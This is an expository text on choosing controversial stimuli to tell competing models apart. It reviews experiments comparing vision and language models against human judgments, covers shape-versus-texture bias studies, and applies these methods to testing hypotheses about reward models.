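Researchers who collect preference data also look for informative pairs, but they often want different ones. In active preference learning, an algorithm chooses which pairs people label so that a reward model can learn from fewer labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a pool, so they query near-ties, where the estimated margin is close enough to zero that its sign is uncertain. They can skip a pair if the margin's confidence interval is wide but entirely above zero, because the preferred response is already clear.

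Older criteria do not depend on where the interval lies. G-optimal design reduces the largest prediction variance over the pool, and D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) chooses pairs by how much their labels should improve the language model that developers eventually train. Its method generates many answers but has people label only a few pairs, because human labels cost more than generated answers.

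None of these aims is the same as deciding between hypotheses. If two hypotheses both give the first answer in a pair a probability of 0.5, the response can't favour either hypothesis. If one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but a single response is expected to yield 0.49 nats of information about which hypothesis is right. An algorithm that uses only the average would treat the two pairs as equally uncertain.

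DiMattina and Zhang describe a simulation that compared ways of choosing stimuli to tell whether a simulated neuron added its inputs or multiplied them. After a first phase of fitting both models, a standard statistical criterion picked the right one only about half the time. Another 500 stimuli chosen to discriminate between the models raised this to 24 runs out of 25. Stimuli chosen to estimate the parameters more precisely helped only moderately, and random stimuli didn't help at all.

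### When people decide

Box and Hill's calculation assumes that one of the candidates is true. Atkinson (1970), in *Tests for Discrimination Between Models*, distinguishes the question of which model is true from whether the data show that some models fit better than others. The second question makes sense even if all the models are wrong. Studies with human adjudicators mostly address it, by comparing how accurately each model predicts people's responses.

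A model's accuracy should be judged against how much people agree with each other. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, no model can predict more than 70% of individual choices, so 68% is close to the best possible. If they split 95 to 5, 68% is poor. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Golan and colleagues had to estimate it from a limited number of people, so they calculated a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they predicted each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's. A perfect model could beat that, because an average over a few people is noisy. No model can beat the upper bound on the same data, because they calculated it from the single set of predictions that best fitted everyone in the experiment, including the person being predicted.

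A difference in accuracy might still be due to the particular people or images tested. Golan and colleagues checked this by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing data with replacement. They did this 100,000 times, resampling both people and images each time. Resampling only people would have tested whether the result held for new viewers of the same images, so a model that did well by chance on a few images would have kept its advantage in every sample.

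Comparing many models also increases the risk of a false positive. Their first experiment involved 45 comparisons. If these were independent and there were no real differences, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would give a 90% chance of at least one false positive. This is only a rough guide, because comparisons that share models aren't independent. They used the Holm–Šidák correction, which orders the p-values, applies the strictest threshold (about 0.0011 here) to the smallest, and relaxes the threshold for each one after that.

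These checks all take the experiment as given, whereas model recovery tests whether it could have identified the right candidate. Researchers generate artificial responses from one candidate, add realistic noise, run the planned analysis and see whether it picks that candidate. They repeat this for every other candidate. If the analysis often picks the wrong candidate in these simulations, its choice on real data is weak evidence.

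Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) simulated their experiment in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* before asking people how different pairs of faces looked. The candidates were six neural networks with the same architecture but different training. To avoid making the test too easy, they generated the simulated judgments from one trained copy of a network and predicted them with another copy. They ran 2,000 simulations for random faces, for pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different, and for faces chosen to be controversial. The controversial faces most often identified the network that had generated the judgments, especially when the noise was high.

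A high noise ceiling doesn't guarantee that a test can distinguish between models. People agreed well about the evenly spaced faces, but all six networks came close to the ceiling, so the judgments hardly distinguished between the networks. The paper uses accuracy on controversial faces to compare models, not as an absolute score. The same caution applies when ranking reward models, because selecting inputs they disagree on pushes their rates of agreement with the adjudicator towards 50%.

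### When a reward model decides

If the adjudicator is a reward model, most of this noise disappears. Scoring the same pair again returns the same margin, so repeats add no evidence. Scoring new pairs takes very little compute, so it hardly matters whether a test needs 2 trials or 150. The noise ceiling is essentially perfect agreement, so whatever a surrogate fails to predict is something about the reward model that the hypothesis leaves out.

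The uncertainty is now in the hypotheses. In Box and Hill's formula σ² becomes zero, leaving only s_A² and s_B², which describe how far each surrogate's predictions tend to miss. For the padded and terse answers, the length surrogate predicts a margin of +4 and the completeness surrogate −2. Suppose the errors of both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The average evidence from the pair is then 6²/(2s²) nats. If the reward model returns a margin of −1.9, the strength of the result depends almost entirely on s:

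| Typical error s | Average evidence from the pair | Likelihood ratio for completeness after a margin of −1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18 nats | 36 million to 1 |
| 3 points | 2 nats | 7 to 1 |
| 6 points | 0.5 nats | 1.6 to 1 |

The reward model's response is the same in every row. A researcher who estimates s from ordinary pairs will probably underestimate it, because both surrogates can fit those pairs closely and still fail on unusual ones. It's safer to measure the errors on some controversial pairs and use the rest for the test. Even then, nobody should take odds of 36 million to 1 literally, since they depend on the normal distribution being accurate far into its tails.

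It is also easy to overstate the evidence by treating pairs as independent, especially since queries take so little compute that researchers can collect many of them. At 2 nats each, 1,000 independent pairs would yield 2,000 nats. If the surrogates' errors have a correlation of 0.1 across pairs, the 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the total is closer to 20 nats. That is still strong evidence, but more pairs of the same kind would add almost nothing. Researchers can allow for the correlation by bootstrapping over prompts, keeping all the pairs from one prompt or template together. They can also run model recovery with artificial margins, made by adding errors of realistic size and correlation to each surrogate's predictions.

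The conclusion also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the sample and, strictly, to one set of weights, since a model trained the same way from a different pretraining seed might score the same pairs differently.

A judge reintroduces some noise because developers usually sample its verdict at random from the language model's output probabilities, so the same pair can get different verdicts on different runs. Repeating a pair is therefore informative, but testing a new pair is usually better. Suppose the judge's chance of preferring the longer answer averages 0.5 and varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 verdicts, testing 100 pairs once each estimates the average with a standard error of 0.05, while testing 10 pairs ten times each gives a standard error of 0.10. Repeats also can't remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes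 first. To correct for that tendency, the researcher has to run each pair in both orders.

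## Experiments with images

Researchers have used controversial images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and faces to compare computer models of human vision, mostly neural networks. They compared the models' responses with people's judgments of the same images. Several of these experiments distinguished models that ordinary images could not. It was harder to explain why one model matched people's judgments best, because the models usually differed in several ways at once.

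### Handwritten digits

Golan and colleagues (2020) started with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They tested nine models that classify ordinary digits well, with error rates between 0.24% and 3.21%. Six were discriminative neural networks, which learn only to map an image to a label. Two of those six had adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small image changes designed to fool it.

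Another two models are generative, meaning that they learn what images of each digit look like, then choose the digit that makes the new image most probable. One, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has a separate neural network for each digit. The other, a kernel density estimate (KDE), has no neural network and compares an image's pixels with those of stored examples. The ninth model reconstructs the image as each digit in turn and favours the digit with the smallest error.

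For each of the 36 pairs of models, a computer synthesised images from random noise by maximising the minimum-based score described earlier. The experiment used 20 of these images per pair, 720 in total, plus 100 images of ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, and they could rate several digits highly, or none. A model's accuracy was the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings, averaged over people.

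| Model | Error on ordinary digits | Correlation, all images | Controversial only | Ordinary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS (generative) | 1.00% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Capsule network, by reconstruction | 0.29% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| KDE (generative) | 3.21% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Adversarially trained, first version | 1.07% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
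| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Capsule network, standard | 0.24% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Adversarially trained, second version | 1.47% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

ABS performed best, but no model reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling. The standard capsule network made the fewest errors on ordinary digits but was among the worst models on controversial images.

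On ordinary digits alone, the two generative models came last. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of images, and controversial images outnumbered ordinary ones by about seven to one. Golan and colleagues point out that the true model of human vision should do best on both kinds, so the reversal is evidence that none of the nine models is correct.

The images in which people saw no digit came mostly from pairs of standard discriminative networks. When a discriminative network was paired with a generative model, the image almost always looked like the digit that the generative model had detected. The discriminative networks probably did worse largely because they confidently detected digits that people couldn't see.

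Golan and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that people recognise digits by generative inference. But ABS differs from its rivals in other ways too, and they tested whether some of these explained its advantage. To test the effect of having one network per digit, they trained ten separate discriminative networks. The controversial images for this model looked no more like digits than before. Using features from a network trained on about a million photographs didn't help either. Training the small VGG network on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs as well, so that it could learn what isn't a digit, helped somewhat. Its correlation on controversial images rose from 0.43 to 0.50, compared with 0.67 for ABS. ABS also kept its advantage when the search for controversial images started from real digits instead of noise.

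These checks make the generative explanation more plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the main experiment. For most of them, the researchers inspected the images on their own instead of collecting new ratings. They also ruled out only the alternatives they had thought of.

### Small photographs

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. It compared seven models, which form 21 pairs, using 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with 30 people and newly synthesised images. The results were almost identical, which is good evidence that they didn't depend on a few unusual images.

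| Model | Correlation, all images | Controversial only | Ordinary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-20 (hybrid) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Adversarially trained, first version | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Adversarially trained, second version | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16, first trained on larger photographs | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
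| KDE (generative) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The winner, JEM-20, is a hybrid model trained both to label images correctly and to assign higher probability to real photographs than to other images. Again, no model reached the noise ceiling. JEM-20 won less clearly than ABS had. It did not differ significantly from the two adversarially trained networks on controversial images alone, and VGG-16 did better on ordinary photographs. JEM-20 came first overall because it did fairly well on both kinds of image.

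KDE came second on controversial digits but last here on every measure, so a generative approach is not enough by itself. KDE misclassifies 61% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, which suggests that comparing pixels with stored examples works for digits but not for objects.

The most useful comparison is between JEM-20 and Wide-ResNet. They have the same architecture, and the researchers trained Wide-ResNet with JEM-20's code after switching off the generative part. The two perform about equally on ordinary photographs, but JEM-20's correlation on controversial images is twice Wide-ResNet's. Unlike Wide-ResNet, JEM-20 also adjusts its input in 20 small steps towards a more probable image before classifying it. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the adjustment.

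The instructions to the raters may also have affected the results. In pilot runs, a minority of people rated every synthetic image zero for every category. The researchers then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to rate any hint at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for detecting difficult objects. This produced more varied ratings, but it discouraged participants from answering "I see nothing", which is a legitimate answer that counts against both models. Similarly, an adjudicator that must choose the better of two answers has to name a winner even when it has no real preference.

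### Faces for six networks at once

The 2022 face study by Golan and colleagues used the same architecture, VGG-16, for all six candidate models and varied only their training, to isolate its effect.

| Network | Training images | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Object network | Photographs of objects | Name the object |
| Photo identification | Photographs of faces | Name the person |
| Synthetic identification | Computer-generated faces | Name the invented person |
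| Photo autoencoder | Photographs of faces | Compress and reconstruct the image |
| Synthetic autoencoder | Computer-generated faces | Compress and reconstruct the image |
| Inverse rendering | Computer-generated faces | Recover the settings that produced the image |

The computer-generated faces came from the Basel Face Model, which builds a three-dimensional face from 398 numbers describing its shape and surface. The inverse-rendering network estimates these numbers from a picture, along with the lighting and pose.

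Participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs from identical to maximally different. The researchers predicted each arrangement from the distance between a network's internal vectors for the two faces in each pair. They scored each network by the correlation between its predicted order and the participant's.

The controversial digits each separated two models. Here the researchers wanted a whole set of faces that would separate all six networks. Their design objective works as follows:

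1. Assume that network m is the correct model of human judgment, and use one trained copy of it to generate artificial judgments of the faces.
2. Measure how well a second copy of m, trained from a different random start, predicts those judgments. Call this correlation ψ(m, m).
3. Measure how well each rival m′ predicts them, ψ(m, m′), and take the best.
4. Subtract to get the advantage of the true model, a(m) = ψ(m, m) − max ψ(m, m′).
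5. Repeat with each network as the true one, and combine the results.

The quantity to maximise is

U = Σ p(m) · f(a(m)), where f(a) = −e^(−10a),

and p(m) is the prior probability of each network, here 1/6. The function f penalises a negative advantage heavily and gives little extra credit for a large positive one. Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B, and two possible sets of faces:

| | Advantage if A is correct | Advantage if B is correct | Average advantage | U |
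|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.35 | −1.36 |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

The first set has the higher average, but an experiment using it would tend to favour A even if B were correct. The second set has a higher U, and would tend to identify the right candidate in both cases.

Step 2 addresses a different problem, which is that two copies of the same network may disagree about some faces just because they started from different random weights. A set of such faces could separate particular trained copies without revealing anything about the kind of training. Disagreement between copies lowers ψ(m, m), so the search tends to avoid these sets.

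Each network has 16 layers, any of which might match human judgments best. The objective therefore uses whichever layer of each network best predicts the artificial judgments, so that no effort goes into telling apart neighbouring layers of the same network.

Ninety people took part, and 30 of them judged each of three sets of faces. For randomly generated faces, and for pairs spaced systematically from identical to very different, no network was significantly better than all the others. For the controversial faces, the inverse rendering network did better than each of the other five. The result held for a second controversial set that the researchers optimised from different starting faces.

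Because the networks all had the same architecture, this result is evidence about training, which the digit experiment couldn't provide. But Golan and colleagues noted that the test favoured the winning network, because the Basel Face Model had generated all the test faces and the network had learned to reverse that process.

### A different face generator, a different winner

Four years later, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment to test whether this mattered. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* compared the same six kinds of network using judgments from 864 people. The experiment used three families of faces: frontal Basel faces, Basel faces turned to the side by varying amounts, and photorealistic faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. Each family had 12 random sets and 12 controversial ones, and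 12 people judged each set. Every controversial set started from the same faces as one of the random sets, so any difference between the two came from the optimisation.

The researchers also kept the controversial faces realistic. The search kept each Basel face's settings within two standard deviations of the average face, and for StyleGAN3 it penalized images when a face detector was unsure that they showed a face. The researchers generated 36 sets per family, rejected those with visible flaws, and chose 12 based on how well simulated experiments with them recovered the true network.

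With six networks there are 15 pairs to compare:

| Test faces | Pairs that differed significantly, random faces | Controversial faces | Best networks on controversial faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal Basel | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 | Inverse rendering, object, photo autoencoder, photo identification |
| Turned Basel | 7 of 15 | 14 of 15 | Inverse rendering, photo autoencoder |
| StyleGAN3 | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 | Object, photo identification |

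The networks listed together in the last column did not differ significantly from each other. No network reached the noise ceiling in any condition.

Controversial faces helped most with frontal faces, where random ones separated none of the networks. Random frontal faces probably failed for the same reason that ordinary answers can't separate length from completeness. Guo and colleagues explain that faces that differ more in overall shape usually also differ more in colour and surface detail, so networks sensitive to different features predict similar judgments. StyleGAN3 faces vary in many more ways, and random ones already separated most of the networks, so optimisation added little.

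Optimisation mostly preserved the order of the networks within each family while widening the gaps between them. For example, on turned Basel faces, the lead of inverse rendering over the synthetic autoencoder grew from 0.07 to 0.31. These figures are differences in correlation on a transformed scale that stretches values near 1. In the one clear exception, inverse rendering beat synthetic identification by 0.10 on random StyleGAN3 faces but lost to it by 0.09 on controversial ones.

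The new results qualify the 2022 finding in two ways. First, in the original kind of test, with frontal Basel faces, inverse rendering again had the highest average but significantly beat only the two other networks trained on synthetic faces. Its lead of 0.03 to 0.05 over the three networks trained on photographs was not significant. One possible reason is that the 2022 statistical test allowed for variation between viewers but not between faces, and the replication added only one more set of faces. The researchers may also have trained the new networks somewhat differently.

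The second, more serious qualification is that inverse rendering fell behind the object network by 0.29 and photo identification by 0.24 on controversial StyleGAN3 faces. Its earlier success evidently depended on the source of the test images. Familiarity with Basel faces can't be the whole explanation, since the synthetic autoencoder had trained on the same faces and did worst on both kinds of controversial Basel faces. Inverse rendering seems to capture something about how people compare Basel faces, but there is no good evidence that it is the best account of how they compare faces in general.

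Inverse rendering, photo identification and the object network tied for first place when Guo and colleagues pooled all six conditions. But four of the six used Basel faces, and with more photorealistic conditions, inverse rendering would probably have dropped out of the tie.

Even a comparison that changes only one thing can depend on the test images. The two autoencoders had the same task, and the one trained on photographs did better by 0.22 on controversial frontal faces, even though those faces were synthetic. This suggests that realistic training images help, but of the two identification networks, the one trained on synthetic faces did better by 0.19 on controversial turned faces. This kind of comparison isn't possible for inverse rendering, because its training requires the exact settings behind every image, which nobody knows for a photograph.

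The significance tests probably also overstate the evidence a little. A network may have an advantage on some faces and not on others, and a full analysis would account for this. Guo and colleagues tried to do so, but the calculation was unstable, so they used a simpler model. The large differences would very likely remain significant under a stricter analysis, but some of the small ones might not.

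The same risk exists with text. If one language model writes all the controversial answers, a hypothesis may predict the reward best because it suits that model's style, so it's worth repeating the test with answers from a different source.

### Images that set shape against texture

In all of these experiments, a search based on the models' own responses shaped the images. Another approach is to choose two features and build images in which they conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image classifier, recognise objects by shape or rely more on texture, such as fur or skin.

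Ordinary photographs can't be used to distinguish between these hypotheses, because a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat. The researchers first tried silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but the images were very unlike the photographs the networks had been trained on, so the failure might have had nothing to do with texture. The researchers then used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and gives it the local patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin.

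The 1,280 cue-conflict images came from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, covering 16 categories. All four networks in the test had classified every source picture correctly. People and networks then assigned each cue-conflict image to a category. Shape bias is the number of answers that matched the shape, divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

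The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the category. The network's shape bias rose to 81%. This is a valuable check on the method, because the measure moved in the expected direction when the training images changed. The result also shows that the architecture doesn't force a network to prefer texture.

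*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object. When the background was made white and its texture then gradually restored, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly. The measured bias therefore depends partly on how much of each cue the image contains.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the textures contain other information, including colours and pieces of outline. The human results may also be skewed, because participants answered by clicking on icons of each object's outline. Burgert and colleagues proposed removing one feature at a time instead of making two compete. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its shape. They then measured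 how much of the original accuracy remained.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth away texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Shuffle a 3 × 3 grid (overall shape) | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Shuffle a 6 × 6 grid (local shape) | 28% | 62% | 76% |

They concluded that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the changes were not equally strong. By their measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network might lose less accuracy from smoothing simply because smoothing removed less information.

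A third approach presents each cue separately. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a new set of clean shape images and clean texture images. They measured ResNet-50's texture preference as 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images and 0.49 on their own, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. This comparison changes several things at once, since the categories and the scoring formula are new and the cues no longer compete.

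Their criticisms of the original measure are more convincing than the new number. People agreed poorly about which texture the old images contained. Agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may have answered by shape partly because they couldn't identify the texture. The ratio also doesn't show how often a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The ratio excludes answers that match neither cue, which made up about half of all answers on the old images for the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, even with a restricted list of labels.

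### What a result says about a feature

The dispute about texture is partly about what the question means. Suppose a network adds 3 units of evidence for the category that the texture suggests and 2 for the category that the shape suggests, then chooses the category with the most evidence. An experiment with cue-conflict images would find a complete texture bias, because texture always outweighs shape. An experiment that removed texture from ordinary photographs, where both cues suggest the same category, would find no loss of accuracy, because the shape is enough. Both findings would be correct, and the network uses both features.

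A cue-conflict result therefore supports only the claim that one of two features usually determines the answer when they disagree in these particular versions and amounts. It doesn't show that the network ignores the other feature. It also doesn't show that the named feature is responsible, unless the researcher has checked that nothing else changed with it.

The amounts matter just as much for reward models. A model that gave one unit of reward per 100 words and one per correct point would score the padded answer (300 words, two correct points) and the terse one (100 words, four correct points) at 5 each. Adding 50 words to the padded answer would make the model appear to reward length over completeness, and removing 50 would make it appear to do the opposite. To avoid this, a researcher can vary the length and the number of correct points separately and estimate how much each contributes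 to the score.

Images built from models' disagreements can show that one whole model predicts people's responses to these images better than another does. The digit experiment showed this for ABS without identifying any feature that people use. A claim about features needs candidates that differ in only one known respect, and even the face networks only partly met this condition. They shared an architecture but differed in training, so the results concern training tasks and training images, and the researchers could only infer which facial features the networks had learned to use for each task. However, model-driven search can find differences that nobody has thought to name.

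Surrogates for a reward model can combine the two approaches. A researcher can build two surrogates that differ in a single named feature, then search for answers on which they disagree, as in the experiments with digit models. If a surrogate with a term for repetition predicts the reward model's scores much better than the same surrogate without it, that is evidence that the reward model responds to repetition, or to something that varied with repetition in the test answers.

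## Experiments with sentences

The image experiments changed pixels a little at a time. This doesn't work for sentences, because no word is halfway between "guns" and "finds", and readers notice every word that changes. Researchers who write adversarial text therefore try to preserve the meaning with rules of thumb, such as swapping in synonyms, but these often fail. A search for controversial sentences doesn't need such rules, because it doesn't have to preserve the meaning.

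When people rate single sentences on a fixed scale, their ratings are also unstable, because each one depends partly on the sentences they have just read. In 2023, Golan and colleagues therefore showed people two sentences at a time and asked which one they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing. People judge each sentence against the other, so earlier sentences affect their answers less.

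This format suits reward models because the people who label their training data usually make the same kind of choice. A language model gives every sequence of words a probability, and the difference between two sentences' log probabilities works like a reward model's margin. A pair is controversial if this difference has opposite signs under two models.

### Replacing one word at a time

Golan and colleagues compared nine language models, all from 2020 or earlier. The 2-gram and 3-gram models are tables of how often sequences of two or three words occur. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The other five are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, while BERT, RoBERTa, XLM and ELECTRA use the words on both sides.

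The search starts from a natural sentence n, eight words long, from the website Reddit. To make a sentence s that model A rejects and model B accepts, it tries to

minimise log p_A(s), subject to log p_B(s) ≥ log p_B(n).

1. Pick one of the eight word positions.
2. Search a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that lowers A's log probability most without taking B's below its value for n. (For the slower models, the search tries only promising words.)
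3. Make the replacement if it lowers A's log probability, then move to another position.
4. Stop after eight failed attempts in a row.
5. Return to n and repeat with the models' roles swapped.

In one case BERT had to accept the new sentence and ELECTRA had to reject it:

| Sentence | Log probability, BERT | Log probability, ELECTRA | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There were no guns in the Bronze Age. | −48.48 | −30.40 | 10 |
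| There is rich finds from the Bronze Age. | −48.46 | −44.34 | 0 |

The search changed four of the eight words. BERT's log probability rose by 0.02, so the new sentence only just meets the constraint. ELECTRA's fell by 13.94, which makes the new sentence about a million times less probable than the original under that model. All ten people also judged the original more probable. The grammatical error should have lowered BERT's probability, but perhaps "finds" fits so well with "Bronze Age" that it offset this.

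Swapping the roles produces a second synthetic sentence. The sentence meant to score low under A is s₁, and the one meant to score low under B is s₂. If both searches make progress, A ranks the three sentences s₂ ≥ n > s₁ and B ranks them s₁ ≥ n > s₂. The two synthetic sentences are then always controversial, and people can also compare each of them with the original.

Golan and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting sentences for each of the 36 pairs of models. For each pair, they kept the ten results with the largest sum of the two drops in log probability, while making sure that the starting sentences ranged from improbable to probable. With a sum, a large drop can make up for a small one. The digit experiment used the minimum to prevent this.

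They also selected 360 controversial pairs from about 230,000 unedited Reddit sentences. In each pair, one model ranked the first sentence in its top half and the second as low as possible, and the other model did the reverse. They used ranks because raw log probabilities have different ranges in different models.

### What people chose

One hundred native English speakers took part, in ten groups of ten. Each group judged different sentences, so the experiment amounted to ten small replications, and a significant result had to hold across both people and sentences. Each person judged 165 pairs, 12 of which contained a sentence and a scrambled copy of it. Golan and colleagues replaced 21 people who got more than one of these 12 wrong.

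| Type of pair | Pairs on which at least 9 of 10 people agreed | Models significantly below the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Random natural sentences | 52.2% | None |
| Controversial natural sentences | 36.6% | All but GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA |
| Two synthetic sentences | 60.0% | All but GPT-2 |
| Natural sentence and synthetic version | 67.6% | All nine, when the model had to accept the synthetic sentence |

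On random pairs, all nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, with no significant differences between them. Any two models ranked the same sentence first in 84.5% of these pairs on average. Controversial natural pairs showed that GPT-2 was more accurate than every other model except RoBERTa, even though there were only 80 of these pairs for each model (ten against each of its eight rivals), compared with 90 random pairs.

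Synthetic pairs separated the models further. The RNN and the two n-gram models fell far below 50% accuracy, which means people usually preferred the sentence these models ranked lower. GPT-2 did best but made some severe errors. For example, it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log probability of −40.45 and "You can reach his stories on an instant" a lower one, −64.92, but all ten people chose the second sentence.

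When people compared a natural sentence with a synthetic version that a model rated at least as probable, they usually preferred the natural one. Every model did worse than chance on these pairs. When GPT-2 rated the synthetic sentence at least as probable as the natural one and the 2-gram model rated it less probable, people chose the synthetic sentence in only 22 of 100 judgments. The 2-gram model, though the weakest, could therefore help expose errors in GPT-2, the strongest.

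No model, including the 2-gram model, fell significantly below the noise ceiling on the pairs where its role was to reject the synthetic sentence. This doesn't show that the 2-gram model judges sentences well. Most word replacements probably make a natural sentence worse, so a model that scored every edited sentence below the original would usually be right. These pairs are useful for finding a model's errors but not for ranking models. Testing reward models only on good answers and damaged copies of them would have the same weakness.

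People agreed least about the controversial natural pairs, probably because people had written both sentences and often neither was flawed. (If everyone guessed, nine of ten people would agree on about 2% of pairs.) *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human ratings per example, found that models' ratings matched the average human rating less well where annotators disagreed. Searching for pairs that models disagree about may therefore return many that people disagree about too, so it's worth collecting several judgments of each pair.

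Unanimous answers can also mislead. All ten people thought "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" more likely than "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him", while GPT-2 gave the second a much higher probability. Vernon Roche is a video-game character, and both sentences came from Reddit, where people often discuss games. GPT-2's ranking might be reasonable for Reddit, even if it didn't match what these ten people expected to encounter.

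Over the whole experiment, taking people's confidence into account, GPT-2 ranked first, followed by RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BERT, with the 2-gram model last. All nine models were significantly below the noise ceiling. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 could explain nearly all the explainable variation in brain responses to natural sentences. Golan and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how that study fitted GPT-2's internal vectors to the brain data. They give more weight to its use of natural sentences, in which the features a model relies on may correlate with the different features that matter to people.

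Golan and colleagues also acknowledge that their results show where the models fail but not why, because the models differed in training text, architecture and training task at once. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, but BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence follows another. The researchers suggest that training a model only to predict words brings it closer to human judgment, but RoBERTa also trained for longer on more text, which could equally explain its advantage. In a later analysis, they found that GPT-2 was more likely than people to prefer sentences whose words were unrelated in meaning. This remains a hypothesis to test, because nobody had varied that feature separately.

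### Two calculations from the same network

A follow-up experiment did isolate one difference. GPT-2 gives a sentence's log probability directly, as the sum of the log probabilities of its words from left to right. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it's less clear how to get the probability of a whole sentence from them. A popular method, pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), hides each word in turn and adds up

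log p(word | all the other words).

Golan and colleagues instead started with every word hidden and revealed the words in a random order, adding up

log p(word | the words revealed so far).

They averaged the result over 100 random orders.

On random natural pairs, PLL predicted people's choices at least as well as the new method. The researchers then synthesised 40 pairs for each network on which the two calculations disagreed, and 30 people judged all 120. The new method did much better for all three networks. In one pair, everyone preferred the first sentence:

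| Sentence | BERT, PLL | BERT, new method |
|---|---|---|
| I found so many in things and called. | −55.14 | −55.89 |
| Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone. | −22.84 | −162.31 |

PLL fails on the second sentence because the network splits long words into pieces. When all but one piece of "Khrushchev" is visible, the missing piece is easy to guess, so every piece gets a high probability and the total hardly reflects how unlikely the whole word is in that sentence. With the new method, the network has to predict the first revealed piece while the others are still hidden, so an unexpected word lowers the total.

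Each network's weights were the same in both calculations, so the calculation must have caused the difference. This is close to comparing two surrogates that differ in a single term, and ordinary data would, if anything, have favoured the wrong one. The result matters less to someone who only needs to rank ordinary sentences, since PLL works well on those. It also complicates the main ranking, because the method that replaced PLL may not be the best possible either. Golan and colleagues say this could explain part of GPT-2's lead over the networks that need the new method.

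### Later tests against people

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its first place is now mainly of historical interest, but newer models don't necessarily match people better. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), 126 people compared 500 pairs of sentences with the same phrases in different orders. GPT-2 and OLMo 7B models matched their judgments best, and instruction-tuned models often did worse than their base models. The pairs weren't selected to make models disagree, so they may understate the differences between models.

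A more capable model can be less like people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested models on sentences that people find hard and on matched easier ones. Most models showed the same gap in performance as people, but the weakest did badly on both kinds of sentence and the strongest did well on both. The strongest models therefore fail to predict which sentences people find hard, because they don't make the mistakes people make.

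*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* describes a method for finding sentences and images on which models' internal representations agree or disagree. All the models had trouble predicting people's brain responses to the sentences on which their representations differed most, although those responses were as reliable as responses to random sentences. These sentences revealed a shared weakness, so they were of little use for choosing between the models.

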